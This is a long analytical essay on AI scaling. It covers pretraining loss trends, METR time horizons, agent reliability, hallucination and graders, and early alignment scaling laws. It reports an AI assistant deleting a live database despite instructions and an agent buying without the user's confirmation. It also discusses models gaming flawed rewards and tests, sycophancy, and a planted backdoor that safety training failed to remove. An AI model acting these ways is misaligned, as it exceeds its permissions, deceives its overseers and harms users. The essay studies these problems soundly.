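| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

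The critics were right about the earlier period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining, especially in reasoning. Marcus was wrong to expect the slowdown to last. About three months after his article, loss began falling faster than at any time in OpenAI's published record.

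OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of held-out code behind that record is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. This might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again. The choice of text may matter more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains come from deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code would lower the loss on a test made of code, even if the model became no better at reading contracts.

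Even if the acceleration is real, it may not continue. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems and used a backlog of research and spare compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, averaging over the whole period makes more sense. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and OpenAI's first major mathematical proof in September 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year, which is twice the pace before the break but less than a third of the pace after it.

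This explanation partly supports both sides. Larger training runs eventually worked, as defenders of scaling had predicted. But for two years a well-funded company couldn't turn extra money into much better pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim of "continuous and predictable gains".

### Where the sceptics were wrong, and where they weren't

AI models can now do mathematical reasoning that was predicted to stay out of their reach. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

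Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Their proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A computer program checked both proofs line by line, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the model's reasoning.

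These results relied heavily on compute at inference. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. The method also fits Sutton's lesson better than it fits the slogan that scale is all you need, since it combines a trained model with a very large search. Marcus could fairly reply that a proof checker is an explicit logical program, the kind of component he has long wanted researchers to combine with neural networks. But the central network is an LLM, and in 2025 he doubted that building larger LLMs would get companies this far.

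In 2022 Marcus suggested that there might not be enough compute in the world to make scaling work. He cited a manuscript estimating that mastering Big Bench, a popular test at the time, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. Models have since mastered much harder tests with a tiny fraction of that electricity. The estimate was wrong because it didn't account for changes in methods.

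Sutskever's complaint about generalisation has held up better. Epoch AI looked for faster progress in capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models and found it on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such tasks. If so, models improved most at what companies trained them to do, and the improvement carried over less well to an unusual task. One test is weak evidence, though, and Epoch made the comparison before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

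Hooker was right to warn against reading too much into loss or test scores. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed SWE-bench, a standard automated test. METR adds in *Notes*, its list of research updates, that taking benchmark scores at face value could make agents look more useful than they are. A test can check that code works, but maintainers also care whether they can understand it later.

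Some of Marcus's other predictions have held too. Models can now prove theorems, but they still state falsehoods confidently and fail unpredictably. The question of AGI is unsettled, partly because people disagree about what would count. Altman calls it "a weakly defined term", and sceptics can always point to something models do badly.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. This makes it harder to decide whether the next model is worth paying ten times as much for.

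### More compute or better methods?

If better methods produced most of the progress, companies might have got similar results with much less hardware. The published data don't settle whether they did. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI plotted them against dates. A fall in loss could therefore come from a bigger training run, better data, a better design or all of them.

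*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that have equal pretraining loss but different dates. Their capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. By this rough estimate, about half of the progress in open models came from something other than better pretraining. That half can't all be credited to better methods, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, which are closed.

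Compute and methods are also hard to separate in principle. Patel and Han measured how much compute better designs saved in small training runs, but they think the designs' main contribution was to make very large runs possible. As networks grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs short, and much research goes into solving these problems. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a related problem, in which a new design saves only 10 per cent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that never trained the large model would see little benefit and might reasonably discard the design.

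Researchers also need compute to find better methods. They test a new design or mix of data by training a model with it, and usually find that it doesn't help. In 2024, only a minority of OpenAI's research and training compute went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the hardware that critics describe as a bet on size is therefore used for the research that they say the field needs.

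The best evidence on how fast methods are improving comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

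Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work but receives access and free model use from the companies it evaluates.

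Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that there was an acceleration but gives AI less than half the credit. The argument uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubled the research labour and nothing else changed, progress would be only 46 per cent faster, because the extra ideas would queue for the same chips. Labour would have to grow about 3.5 times to double the pace without more compute. But if research compute doubled as well, the pace would double too. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments draw on a different part of the budget.

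A simpler explanation than AI assistance may be that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's showed a similar jump a year later. If this explanation is right, each company's pace doubled once because of one new method, and there is less reason to expect another doubling. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but so much of it is redacted that the explanation remains plausible.

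Which explanation is right affects what further investment is worth. If current models speed up the search for better ones, part of the return on today's spending will be cheaper progress later, which would provide a mechanism for Altman's claim about rapidly rising value. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds would lead to superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, investors would be paying for a one-off gain that competitors already have.

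### Cheaper results and the question of value

Costs have fallen even faster than Altman predicted. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. That is much faster than the average rate, which would have cut the cost less than 50-fold over the same period.

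Falling costs are one of scaling's clearest benefits for users, though scale isn't the only cause. Better chips and methods also lower costs, and developers often train small, cheap models on the output of large, expensive ones. The first company to reach a new level of capability usually pays far more than those that follow. This is the strongest form of Hooker's point, and it is a problem for investors. If prices fall as fast as costs, work that earns a developer a dollar this year will earn about eight cents next year. To keep its revenue steady, the developer would have to sell 13 times as much of that work or offer something better.

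Demand has grown quickly for at least one AI company. The *Atlantic* article that Marcus quoted in 2025 put Anthropic's revenue for that year at $2 billion to $4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17 billion. That is much faster growth than in the cloud companies' capital expenditure, which roughly doubled in 2026. It is consistent with value growing as quickly as Altman claimed, but also with Anthropic taking customers from competitors, or with businesses trying out tools they will later drop. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written in December 2025, Marcus cited an MIT study in which 95 per cent of companies saw little return from generative AI. Higher sales since then are encouraging because they show that customers are willing to pay, but they don't prove that those customers are making money from what they buy.

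AI revenue still has to grow a lot to cover the spending. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in commitments it has due in the year after September. Marcus also cites an estimate by the writer Ed Zitron that the big technology companies need $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. Famous proofs will bring in almost none of that, so most of it would have to come from ordinary work such as programming, accounting and customer service, where there is often no program to check the answer.

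## Does scaling make models reliable?

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it would complete the task about 90 per cent of the time. Small improvements are therefore valuable. Halving the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

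A sceptic can therefore argue that a model with excellent test scores may still be useless for long jobs. A defender can reply that scaling only has to keep reducing the error rate for models to complete much longer jobs. Both assume that a model can't correct its mistakes. But agents can run their code and try again if it crashes, so researchers measure performance on long tasks directly.

### How long a task can a model finish?

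The usual measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR. The organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. By early 2026 the set had about 230 tasks, and the time they took a person ranged from a second to more than 20 hours. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

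p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitted number h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

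Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |

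In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

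The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

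METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Opus 4.6's results with all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes. The 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time, fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered data described a strictly better model. This happened because the fitted curve could be steeper once it had no failures on short tasks to accommodate. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy work therefore have little effect on the 50 per cent horizon, or even raise it, but they greatly reduce the amount of work a customer can safely hand over.

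### From half the time to nearly always

Few customers would hand over work that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate what an agent can do at higher levels of reliability. Suppose that each extra minute of human working time in a task brings the same risk of failure. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50 per cent horizon T as its half-life:

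p(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

If an agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), where T is the length of task it completes half the time, then the longest task it completes with probability q is given by t/T = ln q / ln 0.5. For q = 0.8 this is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of T. For q = 0.99 it is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145, about a seventieth. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

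The measured 80 per cent horizons are worse than this. In the table above they are between a fifth and a tenth of the 50 per cent horizons. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, which can be written as

p(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate is high at the start and declines as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction, and puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two versions give:

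| Success rate wanted | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's estimate of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 at 80 per cent is lower than either version predicts, though its confidence interval includes the second version's prediction. The bottom row is a long extrapolation. Ord points out that Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

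METR expects the horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as the others, and Ord found that k hardly changed as models improved. If both are right, models will become reliable, but after a delay. If k is 1, the 99 per cent horizon must grow about 70-fold to reach today's 50 per cent horizon, which takes six doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace. If k is 0.6, it must grow about 1,160-fold, which takes ten doublings, or three years. This is probably the best argument that scaling will make models reliable, and it gives investors a date to plan around.

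The argument has two weak points. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon rose 2.4-fold but the 80 per cent horizon rose only 1.4-fold, although the confidence intervals are so wide that the difference may be noise. More fundamentally, a model with a fixed chance above 1 per cent of failing at any task, however easy, would never reach 99 per cent reliability. METR assumed in one of its alternative fits that no model succeeds more than 99.5 per cent of the time, because people fail at trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 per cent of the time.

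### Do the same tasks fail every time?

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1, so such a value doesn't establish that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task. Suppose that the failure rate within each task is constant, but half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Lengthening the tasks from zero to one hour reduces successes by 27 per cent. Lengthening them from eight hours to nine reduces successes by less than 5 per cent, because the agent was already failing nearly all the hard tasks.

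In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that the usual curves are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises during a task. Repeating the same tasks gives more information. If every task had the same constant failure rate, an agent would succeed four times out of four with probability 0.5^(4t/T), so the horizon for four straight successes would be a quarter of the ordinary one. With k at 0.6 for every task, it would be a tenth. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that the horizon for four straight successes was shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of only about 2.3. Another found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

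Much of what looks like random failure therefore comes from particular tasks that a model can't do. This is partly good news for customers, because they can learn to stop assigning the kinds of job that an agent fails every time. But mixed results, where a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, seem to be more common on very long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

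Zhao also tested whether steps become harder when they belong to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple sums, each using the previous result. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. A second small model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If larger models behave the same way, multiplying per-step success rates from short tasks will overestimate success on long ones, and splitting a long job into short ones will help where possible.

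### More accurate, but not much more consistent

Time horizons mix what a model can do with how dependably it does it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. They took their categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
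- Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, rearranged data and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules it was given, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each model five times on every task. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They also reworded every instruction five times and deliberately broke some of the tools.

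Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. They handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a problem.

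The consistency measure makes some improvements look like failures. If a model solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, and a model that improves from solving a task 10% of the time to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0, even though customers would prefer it. Some of the stagnation in consistency may therefore reflect models that are partway to mastering their tasks. This objection doesn't apply to the models' trouble with reworded instructions, or to the finding that on GAIA, some of the newest models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than earlier models' did.

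Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models were right more often, but also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier versions had avoided. Those models came before reasoning training. In newer data, calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, so it is no longer generally true that larger models are less reliable.

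The newest models Rabanser tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. This was one employer's judgement of its own kind of work, and it doesn't separate reliability from ability. Still, the result is notable because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's general index of capabilities.

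### Why models state falsehoods

The reliability problem that most users meet is hallucination, in which models present false statements as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Their explanation links writing to an easier job, sorting statements into true and false. A text predictor can serve as a sorter if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model gave almost no probability to falsehoods, the sorter would make almost no mistakes. So wherever even the best sorter must make mistakes, a model that matches the statistics of its training text must produce some falsehoods. Its rate of false statements is at least twice the sorter's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements, minus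 some small corrections.

Scaling helps with facts that appear often in the training text or follow a pattern. It helps much less with facts that appear only once, and any collection of text will have plenty of those. For example, no rule predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that doesn't remember it can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They say their analysis doesn't rely on next-word prediction or on the type of neural network, so a new design wouldn't automatically avoid the problem.

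The theory applies to models that have to give an answer. A model can avoid stating falsehoods by saying "I don't know" when it doesn't know, and training after pretraining can teach it to do this. The definition of hallucination also varies between theoretical results. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a correct proof of a new theorem would be a hallucination.

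Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing largely on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so it should guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the average score for guessing is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model should answer "I don't know". When the penalty for a wrong answer is c points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 90 per cent for a penalty of nine.

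Over a whole test, the effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses on the remaining 400 and gets 40 right, while the second leaves them blank.

| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 640 | 360 | 640 | 280 |
| Model that abstains | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

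A company that trains and advertises its models by a score that rewards guessing will end up with models that guess. It could change this by using a different score, without more computing power.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a test that does penalise wrong answers. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" has a narrow definition:

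wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Google both train models at the largest scale available, so scale does not easily explain a fifteenfold difference. Very small models can have low rates too. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 per cent, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in an earlier ranking, at 1 per cent. Even the settings of a single model seem to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 per cent at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis had reported 11 per cent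 at high effort. The tendency to guess seems to result mostly from how companies train and configure their models.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it is wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions. Since it fails to answer 21 per cent correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 per cent, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that answered only a fifth of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 10 per cent would be wrong on just 8 per cent of all questions, but would leave 72 per cent unanswered.

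Whether it is better for a model to guess or to decline to answer depends on the user. Someone looking for the name of a half-remembered film loses little from a bad guess, but a nurse looking up a dose needs the model to decline when it has no reliable answer.

Models' net scores, which reflect both knowledge and guessing, have risen very quickly. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Fable 5.2 now gives between six and seven right answers for every wrong one. Scaling may well explain some of the extra knowledge, but the firm's results don't separate its effect from that of better data and training.

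### What checking can and cannot fix

Defenders of the current approach have a good reply to much of this, which is that nobody has to rely on a single attempt. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then ten attempts will include at least one 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Checking each step also keeps errors from compounding as quickly. In the 100-step task with 99 per cent success per step, if a checker catches nine errors in ten and the model repeats any step that fails the check, about one error per thousand steps will get through. The chance of finishing the task correctly then rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent, with no improvement in the model itself.

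Formal proof is the extreme case, because the checker accepts almost no invalid proofs. OpenAI's agents could produce any number of faulty arguments about the Navier–Stokes problem, as long as one produced a proof that passed. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, but for a famous problem that is far less work than reading the proof.

Most checkers accept some wrong answers, so extra attempts eventually stop helping. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time and a set of software tests wrongly passes 10 per cent of its faulty solutions. Out of 100 attempts, 30 right solutions and 7 wrong ones pass, so an accepted solution is correct 81 per cent of the time, however many attempts the model makes. If the model solves a harder problem only once in 100 attempts, about ten wrong solutions pass for every right one. An imperfect checker is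 therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, even if the model hasn't learned to cheat it.

Repeated attempts also can't help with a task that the model never gets right. GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. On the 19 longest tasks in METR's set, a perfect checker and enough attempts could have raised the number that Opus 4.6 solved reliably from 4 to 14, but it would still have failed the other 5. If no checker exists, taking the most common of several answers removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that recur in most of them. If a model misreads a contract in the same way in nine of ten attempts, the most common answer will be the misreading.

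A lot of paid work is hard to check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on two of them, drawing on MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning also depends on checking answers, so models improve fastest on the tasks where customers can most easily catch mistakes.

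Some work falls between these extremes. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, graders compare each document a model writes with the source documents and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Graders can catch an invented clause this way, but they can't determine whether the advice was wise, which a client may only find out years later in court.

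Actions are harder to check than documents, because a second attempt doesn't undo the first. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. A developer can make an agent ask permission before such steps, which works if the list of dangerous steps is complete and a person reads each request before approving it. But the person is then doing part of the job the agent was supposed to take over. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the tenth may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

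## Does scaling make alignment easier or harder?

Greater ability could make alignment failures rarer or more common, through two mechanisms that operate at the same time.

One way scaling may make alignment easier is by improving models' understanding of what people want. Most instructions leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a shared disk expects it to leave alone the files that colleagues are using, but a weak model may not realise this. A more capable model is better at working out such expectations and at following a long list of rules. If this effect dominates, larger models should break fewer rules, and training them to behave should take relatively less effort.

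The other mechanism comes from flaws in the tests, checkers and human ratings that developers use to train and grade models. A model can score well on all of them without doing good work. A more capable model finds more ways to do this, and the people who check its work are less likely to notice. If this mechanism dominates, scores should keep rising with scale while the quality of the work rises more slowly or falls.

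A cheating rate on its own doesn't show whether a model rarely gets stuck or rarely cheats when it is stuck. Suppose a model can't honestly finish 40 per cent of its tasks and cheats on half of those, so it cheats on 20 per cent of all tasks. A more capable model that can't honestly finish 10 per cent, and cheats on 80 per cent of those, cheats on only 8 per cent of all tasks, although it is much more inclined to cheat when it is stuck. A customer with routine work should prefer the second model, but a customer with very hard work might not.

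### First attempts at a scaling law for alignment

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorted earlier studies by type of risk and found that some problems grew worse with scale and others eased. Larger models were more sycophantic, agreeing with users whether or not they were right. More capable agents given a flawed reward often scored higher on it while doing worse at the real goal. But larger models' stated confidence was more accurate, and training on human feedback improved the test results of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, while it made smaller ones less capable. In one family of models that read images, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut the rate of answers based on the wording alone from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent, but the rate of answers that followed the user's expectations against the picture rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent. Most of these studies compared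 only two to five model sizes.

Canale proposes to measure each problem separately, with a formula modelled on the scaling laws for loss:

B = a × N^α

B is the effort, such as the amount of safety training, needed to bring one kind of misbehaviour below a fixed rate. N is the size of the model, and a and α are fitted numbers. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to model size. If α is above 1, that share grows.

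Canale then tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The last column below shows what each fitted exponent implies over that 144-fold increase in size.

| Problem | α | Effort at the largest size, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stating risky dispositions | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (too uncertain to classify) | 83 times |

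All three exponents are below 1, which favours scaling, but the first two rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several such laws, measurements on small models underestimate the effort that large ones will need. For example, if one problem has an exponent of 0.5 and takes 99 per cent of the effort in a small model, while another has an exponent of 1.2 and takes 1 per cent, the second problem will take half of the effort in a model about 700 times as large, and its share will still be growing.

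Known problems may also be a poor guide to unknown ones. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, in Qwen models of five sizes. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The experiments used one light training method per problem and questions with two possible answers, and Canale makes no claim about the leading companies' models.

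*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, from 0.27 billion to an estimated 1,000 billion parameters. Takemoto gave each of 75 model configurations 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He then measured how much nine factors, such as age and the number of people, affected the models' choices. The distance between the models' pattern and the human one fell by an average of 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance.

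This fits the first mechanism, but the match with people's choices improved slowly as models grew, and size explained only about half of the variation between models. A model can also predict what people would choose and still act differently. A closer match is not always better either, because the nine factors included social status and physical fitness, and few people would want a machine to reproduce the public's average bias on those.

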